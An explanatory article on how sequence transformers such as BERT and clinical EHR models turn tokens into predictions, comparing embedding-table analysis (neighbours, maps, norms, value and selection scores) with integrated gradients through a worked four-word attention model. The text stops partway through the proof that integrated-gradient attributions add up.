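# Embedding analysis and integrated gradients: two ways to find which inputs matter to a sequence transformer

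## How a sequence transformer turns tokens into a prediction

A sequence transformer is a neural network that takes an ordered list of items from a fixed vocabulary and computes a prediction from the whole list. The items can be the words of a film review, the diagnosis codes in a hospital record or short stretches of DNA. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for large language models.

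A sequence transformer can predict well without showing which items in its input list mattered. Embedding analysis tries to identify them from the vectors that the trained network stores for its vocabulary. Integrated gradients divides the network's output for one particular list among the items in that list. What each method measures depends on how the network turns a list into a prediction.

### Tokens and the embedding table

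Each item in the list is a token. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the compromise involved in choosing tokens for text. Using single letters as tokens splits one short sentence about apple pie into 36 tokens. Using whole words requires a very large vocabulary and fails on any word outside it. Current practice is to keep common words whole and build the rest from fragments such as "cious" and "ing". The text model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 such tokens, and it receives a film review as a list of them.

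Medical records don't need this splitting because hospitals already write them in codes. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, built a BERT-style model, BERT-LER, from a database covering about 75 million patients. Its vocabulary has roughly 153,000 entries, including 65,231 ICD-10 diagnosis codes, 22,866 RxNorm drug codes and 4,680 laboratory tests. Each patient is represented as a list of codes in date order. One hypothetical patient is a 40-year-old woman whose list includes prednisone tablets, a shoulder impingement, a low blood pH and "other forms of asthma". From this list, the model computes a probability of 0.60 that she will lose control of her asthma.

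"Token" can mean a token type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, or a token occurrence, which is one appearance of that type at one position in one sequence. Something a person would count as one thing can have several token types. For example, albuterol, a common inhaler drug, has several RxNorm and pharmacy codes, so BERT-LER has several token types for it.

The network computes with numbers, so it first converts each token to a vector by looking it up in the embedding table. This table is a learned matrix that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token type. In the smaller version of BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers and the whole table has about 23 million, a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters. These numbers start out random. BERT's pretraining selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of those, and adjusts the parameters until the network can recover the originals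 from the surrounding text. Fine-tuning on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative, then adjusts every parameter again, including those in the table. An analysis of what a classifier has learned about its vocabulary therefore has to use the fine-tuned table.

The lookup takes no account of context. "Great" gets the same vector in "a great film" and in "a great disappointment".

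### Position and other additions

Without some signal of position, the network would treat a sequence as a "bag of words", as Phuong and Hutter point out. The usual solution is a second table that holds one vector for each position. The network adds this vector to the token's embedding. BERT adds a third vector that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to.

*BEHRT* (2019), an early adaptation of BERT to diagnosis codes, also sums embeddings, in this case for the disease, the patient's age, the position and the visit. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same four, and *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) adds as many as three more for the broader disease groups that contain a code. *INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026), a model for intensive-care records, instead concatenates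 four concept embeddings and a time encoding, then compresses the result with a learned matrix. BERT-LER measures position in days since the first event and uses it in the attention step, described below, instead of adding it to the embedding.

Analysing the token embedding table alone can miss part of the input, because the vector that enters the first layer often includes more than the token's entry in that table. BERT-LER sorts each laboratory result into one of ten percentile bands and adds an embedding for the band to the embedding for the test. A glucose result in the lowest tenth and one in the highest tenth have the same token embedding, so an analysis of the token table alone cannot distinguish them.

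### Attention and layer normalisation

Up to this point each position has been on its own. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update a given position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and passes the results through a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

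weight of token i = exp(score i) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … )

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the step outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by them. Because of the exponential, a score that is higher by 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight. The division by a square root is meant to reduce this effect. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it, long vectors would give dot products so large that small changes to the inputs of softmax would have almost no effect on its output.

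A transformer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own learned matrices, and combines the results. It then adds the position's old vector back in (a residual connection) and applies layer normalisation. For a vector e whose entries have mean m and standard deviation s, this step computes

(e − m) / s × γ + β

where γ and β are learned vectors that rescale and shift each entry. One consequence is that doubling every number in e leaves the result unchanged, so the length of a vector is a poor guide to its influence further on. Each position's vector next goes through a small feed-forward network by itself, followed by another residual connection and another normalisation. That makes one layer. The smaller BERT has 12 of them and the larger one 24. By the end, the vector at the position of "great" is a mixture that depends on the whole review.

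### The classification head and the logit

To get one prediction from many vectors, BERT puts a special classification token at the front of every input and uses the final vector at that position as a summary of the sequence. The classification head multiplies this vector by a learned matrix with one row per class, which gives one logit per class. A logit is the model's raw score for a class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit is enough, and the probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)). The asthma patient's probability of 0.60 corresponds to a logit of about 0.41.

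Logits are often the better quantity to explain, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that the single summary vector discards useful information held at other positions and in earlier layers. Oded and Shahar's model instead learns a query for each medical outcome and uses it to take a weighted average over all positions. If we remove everything before that average, the remaining computation is small enough to do by hand.

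### A model with four words

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, study exactly this remainder, a one-layer attention classifier. It has an embedding for each token type and two further vectors. One is the embedding of the classification token, and its dot product with a token's embedding is the selection score, which decides how much attention the token receives. The other is the output vector. It serves as the class direction, the direction in embedding space along which the score for the positive class rises, and its dot product with a token's embedding is the value score. The output is a logit:

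output = sum over tokens of softmax(selection score) × value score

In this example, each embedding has two numbers, which are the selection score and the value score, in that order. A vocabulary of four words is enough for very simple film reviews.

| Token type | Selection score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0 |
| great | 2 | 1 |
| awful | 2 | −1 |
| superb | −2 | 2 |

For the sequence [film, great], the exponentials of the selection scores are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) = 7.389, which sum to 8.389. "Film" gets a weight of 0.119 and "great" a weight of 0.881. The output is 0.119 × 0 + 0.881 × 1 = 0.881, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 that the review is positive.

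If "superb" replaces "film", the exponentials for [superb, great] are 0.135 and 7.389, and the weights are 0.018 and 0.982. The output is 0.018 × 2 + 0.982 × 1 = 1.018. "Superb" has the highest value score in the vocabulary, but substituting it for a neutral word raises the output by only 0.137 because "great" gets nearly all the attention. In a one-word review, "superb" would get all the weight and the output would be 2.

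These embeddings are hand-picked to make the two scores differ. In a trained model, the embeddings would be learned, and Wu and colleagues prove that even one training step shifts the value scores according to how often each token appears under each label.

This model lacks several features of a real transformer. The least important is the matrix between query and key, which Wu and colleagues leave out because here it would only turn one learned vector into another. Position matters more, since the model gives [film, great] and [great, film] the same output. The most important missing feature is context. In the four-word model, tokens affect one another only by competing for weight, and the output is always an average of fixed value scores. If the word "not" were added to the vocabulary, with any embedding, it could draw attention away from "great" or contribute a negative score of its own,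 but "great" would still have a score of +1. In a full transformer, earlier layers can change the vector at "great" before the final average.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version with one such earlier layer, including a residual connection and layer normalisation, on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell to around 0.00001, compared with around 0.1 for the one-layer model. Context evidently helps a lot in fitting these reviews, and the one-layer model is best used to check arithmetic and find counterexamples.

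### What a gradient measures

The gradient of an output gives, for each input number, how fast the output changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. A token can't change by a small amount, so for a transformer the input numbers are the coordinates of the token embeddings. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of a language model's answers to medical exam questions, uses gradients to measure the effect of a small change in each embedding coordinate.

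In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, which is the same for every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. The analogy is limited because a deep network's gradient changes from one input to the next.

In the four-word model, the gradient on a word's selection coordinate can change sign when the other word in the sequence changes, even though the word's own embedding stays the same. In [film, great], the gradient for "great" is 0.881 on its value coordinate, which equals its attention weight, and 0.105 on its selection coordinate. The selection gradient is positive because more attention to "great" means less to "film", which has a value of zero. In [superb, great], the gradient for "great" is 0.982 on its value coordinate but −0.018 on its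 selection coordinate. More attention to "great" now means less to "superb", which has twice the value, so the output falls.

A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes around the current input. Raising the selection score of "superb" in the same sequence from −2 to 2 would make the two words share the attention equally and raise the output by 0.48, to 1.5. The gradient on the selection coordinate is 0.018 at the starting point, and if it stayed constant, the output would rise by only about 0.07. Someone who looked only at that gradient would conclude that attention to "superb" hardly matters.

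### What the model has learned, and what a token did

A person who asks whether "superb" is important to this model could mean two things. They could be asking about the token type, which is what the model has learned about "superb" in general. The table shows, without reference to any review, that it is a strongly positive word that attracts little attention. They could also be asking about a token occurrence, such as what "superb" did in [superb, great]. It did very little there, but its effect depends on its neighbour.

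Embedding analysis addresses the question about types by comparing vectors across the embedding table. For occurrences, integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input, which gives each occurrence a number for its contribution to the model's prediction for that input.

In the asthma model, a clinician deciding how much to trust the 0.60 needs to know which entries in this woman's record produced it. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has learned to group the albuterol codes together is asking about types, and no single patient's record can answer that. Collecting many occurrences of one type connects the two questions. Du and colleagues use integrated gradients to score the codes in each patient's record for *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, and then use those scores to draw conclusions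 about the whole dataset. They plot each code's scores across their test patients as a median with a band that covers 68% of the scores. Each code has one fixed vector in the embedding table, so the spread within a band must come from the rest of each patient's record and, for laboratory tests, from the result itself.

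## What learned embeddings show about the whole vocabulary

The embedding table of the smaller BERT holds 30,000 vectors of 768 numbers each, too many to read. Every analysis of such a table reduces it to something a person can inspect, such as a list of similar words, a map, or one score per token type. Lists and maps compare embeddings with one another. Value scores and selection scores compare each embedding with a vector that the network uses to compute its output, so they are more direct evidence of which tokens matter. The length of an embedding is harder to interpret. Researchers have often read it as a measure of importance, and some theory supports that reading.

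### Nearest neighbours

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the norm, or length, of a. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To find a token's nearest neighbours, an analyst computes its cosine similarity with every other entry in the table and sorts the results.

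*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) did this for a BERT model fine-tuned to classify IMDb film reviews. The nearest neighbours of "ashamed" were, in order, "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". "Proud" is probably there, despite its opposite sentiment, because BERT learns its embeddings largely by filling gaps in text during pretraining, and "ashamed" and "proud" fit many of the same gaps ("he should be … of himself").

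The four-word model has the same feature. "Great" has the embedding (2, 1) and "awful" has (2, −1), so their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, while the similarity of "great" and "superb" is −0.32. The nearest neighbour of "great" is "awful" because both words attract a lot of attention, but replacing one with the other in [film, great] changes the output from 0.881 to −0.881. A list of neighbours shows which tokens the model represents alike, but not whether any of them affects the prediction or in which direction.

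Oded and Shahar's intensive-care model, INTERVenE, turns a patient's measurements into named intervals, such as a period of high glucose, and represents each interval by a start token and an end token. They compared the vectors that enter the first transformer layer, holding the time fixed, and reported median cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) for four kinds of pair.

| Pair of tokens | Median cosine distance |
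|---|---|
| Start and end of the same interval type | 0.207 |
| Different values of one state or trend, such as high and normal glucose | 0.220 |
| A state and a trend of the same raw concept | 0.305 |
| Different raw concepts, such as glucose and creatinine | 0.442 |

The distances make medical sense, but the model's design accounts for at least part of this. Each token's vector combines four component embeddings, and the start and end tokens of an interval type share three of them. Two values of the same state share two, a state and a trend of the same raw concept share one, and tokens for different raw concepts share none. If the components were random vectors of equal length, and each token's vector were simply their sum, the four distances would be roughly 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An untrained model would show the same order, and Oded and Shahar acknowledge that their measurement doesn't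 separate the effects of design and training.

The second row of the table shows why these distances don't measure importance. High glucose and normal glucose are about as close as the start and end of a single high-glucose interval, although a doctor would look first at the difference between high and normal. To find what drives the predictions, Oded and Shahar used a separate gradient-based attribution, averaged over 300 test patients. For predicting death, severe hypoalbuminaemia, a very low level of the blood protein albumin, had the largest positive score. An elevated aminotransferase, a sign of liver stress, also had a positive score, while a falling trend in aspartate aminotransferase, an enzyme in the same family, had a negative one.

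### Maps of the vocabulary

A map shows many embeddings at once by giving each a position in two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) does it by finding the direction along which the embeddings vary most. If m is the mean embedding, the first component is the unit vector w that maximises

sum over token types of (w · (e − m))²

and the second component does the same among the directions at right angles to the first. The map plots each token type's coordinates along these two directions.

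PCA uses neither the labels nor the vectors that the network later multiplies the embeddings by, so its first component need not align with the class direction. In the four-word model, the first component captures 86% of the variance and places "superb" at −2.9, "film" at −0.2, "great" at 1.1 and "awful" at 2.0. Someone who read this axis as sentiment would conclude that "great" is a negative word, like "awful".

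UMAP, a more recent method, draws maps with tighter clusters. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points in the plane as if linked points attracted each other and all points repelled each other. A review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), explains that such methods are designed to keep neighbours together regardless of their original distances, because two dimensions can't reproduce those distances. The gap between two clusters on a UMAP map therefore has no fixed relation to the distance between them in the embedding table.

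Even the neighbourhoods in a UMAP map can be wrong. In tests on 25,000 images of digits and clothing, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP tends to pull some pairs of close points far apart. UMAP is also partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two maps of nerve-fibre data made with identical settings, but a class of fibres appears to be split in two by another class in only one of them. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) compared repeated runs on 31 datasets and found that the stability of the maps varied widely between datasets.

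*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that a map may need many dimensions to show both neighbours and non-neighbours faithfully, even when the data have very pronounced clusters. However, it also cites earlier work proving that t-SNE, a close relative of UMAP, recovers the overall clusters when the data are well clustered. A map is therefore a reasonable way to look for groups, such as the several codes for albuterol in BERT-LER, provided that someone then checks the groups against distances in the original space. Oded and Shahar took this approach, drawing a UMAP map of their tokens with cosine distance and 15 neighbours per point, but calculating the four medians above from the original vectors.

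### The norm and word frequency

The norm of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. There is a good argument that in some models the norm carries information about a word, even though cosine similarity discards the norm and layer normalisation largely cancels it inside the network.

The argument comes from Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*. They studied skip-gram with negative sampling, a method older than the transformer, which learns a vector u for each word and a second vector v for each word in its role as context, so that the two together predict which words occur near each other. Let p(w′) be the overall frequency of the word w′ in a corpus, and p(w′|w) its frequency within a few words of w. The information gain of w is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

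KL(w) = sum over w′ of p(w′|w) × log( p(w′|w) / p(w′) )

The sum is near zero for a word that can appear anywhere, because it gives almost no information about the words around it. In the corpus Oyama and colleagues used, "the" scored 0.04 and "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, scored 10.31.

The link to the norm follows from the form of the model. When skip-gram is perfectly trained, p(w′|w) is proportional to a fixed base frequency times exp(u · v), where u belongs to w and v to w′. Some reference vector u₀ makes this reproduce the overall frequencies, and a word with that vector has zero information gain. As u moves away from u₀, the logarithms of the predicted frequencies change in proportion to the distance, and the KL divergence grows roughly with its square. Oyama and colleagues show that the average word vector ū is a good stand-in for u₀, which gives

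2 KL(w) ≈ (u − ū)ᵀ G (u − ū)

where G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors. The right-hand side is a squared length, measured after centring and rescaling the vectors. Even the plain squared norm, without this adjustment, followed a straight line against information gain in a corpus of 17 million words. The line accounted for 83% of the variance among words with more than 1,000 occurrences.

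Both quantities are harder to interpret for rare words, because they depend on word frequency for reasons unrelated to meaning. Oyama and colleagues demonstrated this for the KL divergence by shuffling all the words in the corpus. Shuffling destroys every real association between neighbouring words, so the KL divergence should fall to zero for every word, but it remained very large for rare words. A word that occurs ten times has only a small sample of words around it, and a small sample differs from the overall distribution by chance.

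They therefore subtracted the part of each word's score that its frequency would explain. For the KL divergence, they estimated this part by averaging the word's score over ten shuffled corpora. For the norm, they used a low percentile of the scores of similarly frequent words, because retraining on shuffled text would have taken too much computation. They then tested how well each score separated proper nouns, which tend to be informative, from verbs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the correction raised the result for the squared norm from 0.656 to 0.842 and for the KL divergence from 0.651 to 0.826.

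The theory doesn't apply directly to a classifier's embedding table, because it assumes that the model uses the vector to predict words, through skip-gram or a softmax over the vocabulary. Oyama and colleagues extend it to a language model's last-layer vectors, where the relation holds approximately, but a classifier's embedding table is at the input end of the network.

The relation between norm and frequency also varies among transformers. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier research in which frequent tokens had clearly smaller embedding norms than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined the language model OLMo-1B early in training, after 20 billion tokens. With separate input and output tables, nearly all the input norms were still between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their random starting values. With one shared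 table, the norms increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. Sharing the table can therefore change how norm relates to frequency, even though that design choice has nothing to do with the meaning of any word.

In the four-word model, "superb" has the largest norm at 2.83, ahead of "great" and "awful" at 2.24. Its norm is large partly because of its selection score of −2, the same score that causes it to receive so little attention. Squaring the entries removes the sign, so a coordinate that suppresses a word adds as much to the norm as one of the same size that promotes it.

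Frequency also affects distances between embeddings. Conti and colleagues replaced individual words in reviews with their nearest neighbours and measured how far the review's embeddings moved. Rare words produced larger shifts than common ones, and the smallest shifts came mostly from punctuation marks and numbers. They suggest that rare words may carry more meaning, or may be poorly represented, with no close substitute in the table. These explanations have opposite implications for importance, and the experiment can't distinguish them because it didn't measure whether the model's prediction changed.

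Poor representation matters because of how embeddings are trained. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) points out that a row of the embedding table receives no gradient unless its token appears in the current training batch. (A table that doubles as the output layer is an exception, because the output softmax involves every row.) If a token type is missing from a fine-tuned classifier's labelled examples, its embedding is left over from pretraining, and any score computed from it describes general language use instead of the classifier's task.

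### Value scores and signed frequency

The value score of an embedding e is e · v, where v is the class direction. Unlike the norm, it has a sign, and unlike the distance between two embeddings, it relates to the model's output. Its meaning after training depends on what the model learns to encode in it, which Wu and colleagues can partly establish by proof for their one-layer attention model.

Their result uses the signed frequency of a token type s. For n training sequences of T tokens each, with labels +1 and −1, it is

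α(s) = (occurrences of s in positive sequences − occurrences of s in negative sequences) / (n × T)

Suppose the training set has 12 tokens in six two-word reviews. Three reviews are positive ("great film" twice and "superb film" once), and three are negative ("awful film" each time). "Great" has a signed frequency of 2/12 = 0.167, "superb" 1/12 = 0.083 and "awful" −3/12 = −0.25. "Film" occurs three times under each label, so its signed frequency is 0.

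The lemma concerns the first step of gradient descent. The embeddings and the classification token's vector start out random, and the class direction v is a fixed vector of length 1. With a step size of η, the embedding of s after one step is

new embedding = old embedding + (η/2) × α(s) × v + error

Every embedding moves along the class direction by an amount proportional to its signed frequency. In the example, "great" moves twice as far in the positive direction as "superb", and "film" doesn't move, apart from the error.

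This happens because the untrained model's scores are all close to zero. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so every selection score and every value score starts near zero. The model therefore gives each of the T tokens about 1/T of the attention and each label a probability of about one half. The gradient of the loss can reach an embedding by two routes. The first is through the value scores. Each occurrence of s in a positive sequence pushes its embedding towards v with strength 1/T × 1/2, and each occurrence in a negative sequence pushes it equally hard the other way. Adding up these pushes and averaging over the n sequences gives α(s)/2. The second route is through the selection scores, which determine how much attention s receives. This part of the gradient is multiplied by the value scores, which are still almost zero. It shrinks as the embeddings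 have more entries, and it is included in the lemma's error term.

The guarantee is loose at realistic embedding sizes. With high probability, the length of the error is at most 11η divided by the fourth root of the number of entries in an embedding. For BERT's 768 entries, this limit is about 2.1η, whereas the movement along v can't exceed 0.5η. The true error may be far smaller, but the lemma alone doesn't ensure that a model of BERT's width would show the pattern, and it covers only one step. The evidence for trained models therefore has to come from experiments.

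Wu and colleagues trained their models to convergence on 50,000 IMDB reviews and a similarly sized sample of Yelp reviews. They left out three-star Yelp reviews, removed punctuation and very common words, reduced the remaining words to their stems, and dropped every token that occurred fewer than 50 times. In the version with an extra attention layer, the more strongly a token was associated with positive reviews, the higher its value score. This version fit the reviews much better than the one-layer model, but its plots were very similar, so whatever the extra layer learned about combinations of words had little effect on the scores of individual tokens.

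These plots test a slightly different claim from the lemma. The horizontal axis shows the difference between a token's positive and negative occurrences, divided by the token's total occurrences. Signed frequency divides the same difference by the size of the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues divided by the token's total because this gave clearer plots on real reviews. In the six-review example, "great" and "superb" both score 1 on this measure because neither appears in a negative review, but the lemma predicts that "great" moves twice as far. The experiments support the view that a value score reflects how one-sided a token's use is. They provide less evidence about how strongly the score also reflects how common the token is, and dropping the rare tokens removed the cases where the two measures differ most.

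An analyst can easily mistake a rare but perfectly reliable word for a neutral one, because a small value score may mean either that the word is neutral or that it seldom appeared in the training data. Comparing the scores with counts of each token under each label would help to separate these cases and show how much the embeddings add to the counts.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their theory, which is that it describes only how often single tokens occur under each label (first-order statistics) and doesn't explain how a model learns relations between tokens. A film review can be negative because it contains "awful" or because it contains "not" before "great", but the signed frequency of "great" doesn't reflect whether "not" comes before it. Common lists of words to filter out include "not", so the cleaning step may have removed some of the hardest cases from the experiments.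 Wu and colleagues conjecture that in deeper models the early layers pick out combinations of tokens and the later layers classify by the frequencies of those combinations, which have no rows of their own in an embedding table.

### Selection scores

In Wu and colleagues' model, a token type's selection score is e · p, where e is its embedding and p is the embedding of the classification token. The first step of training changes p and these scores only by small error terms. To study what happens next, Wu and colleagues froze the embeddings after that step and trained only p.

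The theorem makes the strong assumption that each sequence contains exactly one informative token, which occurs under only one label, and that every other token occurs equally often under both. If the direction of p converges under this training and the embeddings are long enough, then the informative token in every sequence is among those with the highest selection score. Some uninformative tokens may tie with it, but p can't give all tokens the same score. Under a further condition on the data, only the informative tokens get the top score.

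Real reviews violate the assumption because they contain many sentiment words, but the experiments showed the same tendency. Selection scores on IMDB and Yelp increased with the absolute size of a token's preference for one label, so strongly positive and strongly negative words both attracted attention. "Great" and "awful" follow this pattern in the four-word model, where they have opposite value scores and the same selection score of 2. "Superb" is an exception, with a strong value score but a weak selection score. A trained model would presumably contain few words like it, but they are still possible, and a ranking by value alone would put them at the top.

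### Finding a class direction in a deep transformer

The class direction and the embeddings belong to the same space in the one-layer model. BERT has 12 layers between its embedding table and its classification head, so it isn't obvious that a dot product between an embedding and a class direction means anything there.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) propose that all layers work in roughly the same coordinates, because residual connections carry each vector forward and every layer only adds to it. Multiplying any weight vector by the embedding table then gives a score for every token type, without running the model on any input. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on film reviews and applied this method to the changes in its weights, the highest-scoring words expressed opinions of films. Applying the same multiplication to the difference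 between the head's vectors for two classes would give a value score for every token type.

GPT-2 suits this analysis because it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. BERT has additional non-linear steps before its output, and Dar and colleagues say that their theory doesn't strictly apply to it. They also leave out layer normalisation because, they argue, it changes only a vector's length. But its learned vector γ rescales each entry separately, so it can also change the vector's direction.

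Conti and colleagues tracked the vector at the position of "ashamed" in one review through the layers of a fine-tuned BERT and compared it with the entries in the embedding table. Up to the ninth layer, the closest entry was "ashamed" itself. At the tenth it was second, and at the eleventh it was no longer among the five closest entries, which now included "later", "is" and "and". In this model's last layers, where the classification head operates, the vectors no longer matched the table in any readable way. A value score computed directly from the head of such a model could be close to noise, so it is safer to estimate the scores from the model's outputs.

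### Why one number per token is not enough

Even a perfect value score is a single number, and a ranking by single numbers invites us to treat a prediction as a sum in which each token contributes a fixed amount. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer can't compute such a sum. An additive model has the form

output = b + w(first token) + w(second token) + …

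where b is a constant and w gives each token type a weight. The proof needs only a sequence that repeats one token. For [great], [great, great] and [great, great, great], an additive model gives b + w, b + 2w and b + 3w. In a transformer, identical tokens have identical attention scores, so softmax gives each of k copies a weight of 1/k. The average of k identical value vectors is the same vector again. Everything after the attention step therefore receives the same input whether the word occurs once or fifty times, and the output can't change. The two models agree only if w is zero. Further layers don't help, because each of them again receives a row of identical vectors. In the four-word model, any number of repetitions of "great" gives an output of exactly 1.

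The proof leaves out position embeddings, which make the copies of a word differ. Leemann and colleagues reply that a network with position embeddings would have to undo the softmax separately for an enormous number of possible sequences, which no network of reasonable size could do. BERT's classification token is another gap in the proof, because its share of the attention shrinks as the sequence grows, so the output could in principle depend on length.

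Their experiments are reassuring on both points because they used unmodified models with position embeddings. They generated sequences from a vocabulary of ten words with fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, drew the labels from an additive model and trained several networks on this data. They then tested the networks on repetitions of the word "perfect". An ordinary fully connected network reproduced the additive model's linear increase with some error. The transformers gave almost the same output however often the word appeared, and adding layers didn't change this.

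Their alternative to a single weight is SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, which gives each token type two numbers, a value and a selection score that they call its importance. The output is the softmax-weighted average of the values, the same formula as in the four-word model. Leemann and colleagues use SLALOM as a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one so that a person can read the simple model's parameters.

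When a model follows the formula exactly, a few queries recover each word's value and selection score. A one-word sequence gives that word all the attention, so the output is its value. In the four-word model, [film] gives 0 and [great] gives 1. The output for [film, great] is 0.881, so "great" received 0.881 of the attention. The logarithm of 0.881/0.119 is 2, which is the difference between the two selection scores. A vocabulary of V token types needs 2V − 1 queries, or seven for the four words. Queries can recover only differences between selection scores, because adding the same constant to all the scores leaves every softmax weight unchanged.

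BERT follows the formula only approximately, and the minimal set of queries is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues instead ran the trained models on thousands of random two-token sequences and fitted the two scores to the outputs. This fit uses the whole network, so it does not require finding a class direction in the embedding table.

For IMDB, they compared the fitted scores with a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how often it occurs under each label. Averaged over BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT and GPT-2, the rank correlation was 0.64 for values and 0.34 for selection scores. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that value scores follow label counts and extends it to pretrained models of realistic size. In one review, "the" had a positive value but a very low selection score, so almost any other word could override it.

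SLALOM still assigns fixed properties to each token type. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or sentences, so "great" keeps the same value after "not". Using two numbers per token type instead of one lets SLALOM represent competition between tokens, but not how one token changes the meaning of another.

### Scoring the four-word model

To rank token types, an analyst has to combine the two numbers or choose one of them. Leemann and colleagues suggest multiplying the value by the exponential of the selection score, since the exponential determines a token's share of the attention. The four words then have these scores:

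| Token type | Norm | Value score | exp(selection score) | exp(selection score) × value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| great | 2.24 | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| awful | 2.24 | −1 | 7.39 | −7.39 |
| superb | 2.83 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

By value alone, "superb" beats "great" by 2 to 1. By the product, "great" beats "superb" by 7.39 to 0.27.

Each ranking is correct for some reviews. In one-word reviews, the output is 2 for "superb" and 1 for "great", as the value scores predict. Adding a neutral word reverses the order, so [film, great] gives 0.881 and [film, superb] gives only 0.238. Most reviews contain many neutral words, so the product is the better default for ranking a vocabulary. Only the relative sizes of the products are meaningful, because adding a constant to every selection score would multiply every product by the same factor.

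The product also leaves something out. Leemann and colleagues derive it by asking how the output F changes when a token's presence is turned down slightly from 1. The exact answer is

attention weight × (value score − F)

and the product score keeps the value but drops F. They justify this by noting that F is the same for every token in the sequence. However, the formula multiplies F by each token's own attention weight, so dropping it can change the ranking and even the signs.

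The review [superb, great] is a case where it does. Here the exact expression equals the gradient on each word's selection coordinate, which is −0.018 for "great" and +0.018 for "superb", yet the product score of "great" is 27 times that of "superb". Correcting the score would require F, which depends on the other words in the review, and no row of the embedding table contains those.

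## What integrated gradients measure in one sequence

A gradient can score a single occurrence of a token because it comes from running the network on the whole sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues treat multiplying each input coordinate by its gradient as a reasonable first attempt at attribution. This product is the coefficient times the value in a linear model, but in a deep network it can miss an input that accounts for the entire output.

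### Saturation

Their example has one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then saturates, staying at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the product of gradient and input is also 0, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 produced all of the output.

Softmax saturates too. In [superb, great], "great" already holds 98% of the attention, so small changes to the selection scores hardly change the weights. Replacing "superb" with "film" lowers the output by 0.137, but multiplying each coordinate by its gradient and summing over each word attributes only 0.0006 to "superb", compared with 0.947 to "great".

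Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline to the input. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in output. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts approximates the same average with points 0.02 apart and also gets an attribution of about 1.

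### The formula, and why the attributions add up

Let F be the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The attribution of coordinate i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient with respect to coordinate i along that line, and the factor in front is how far that coordinate moves.

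Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). The proof takes three lines. Write g(α) for the output at the point α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i

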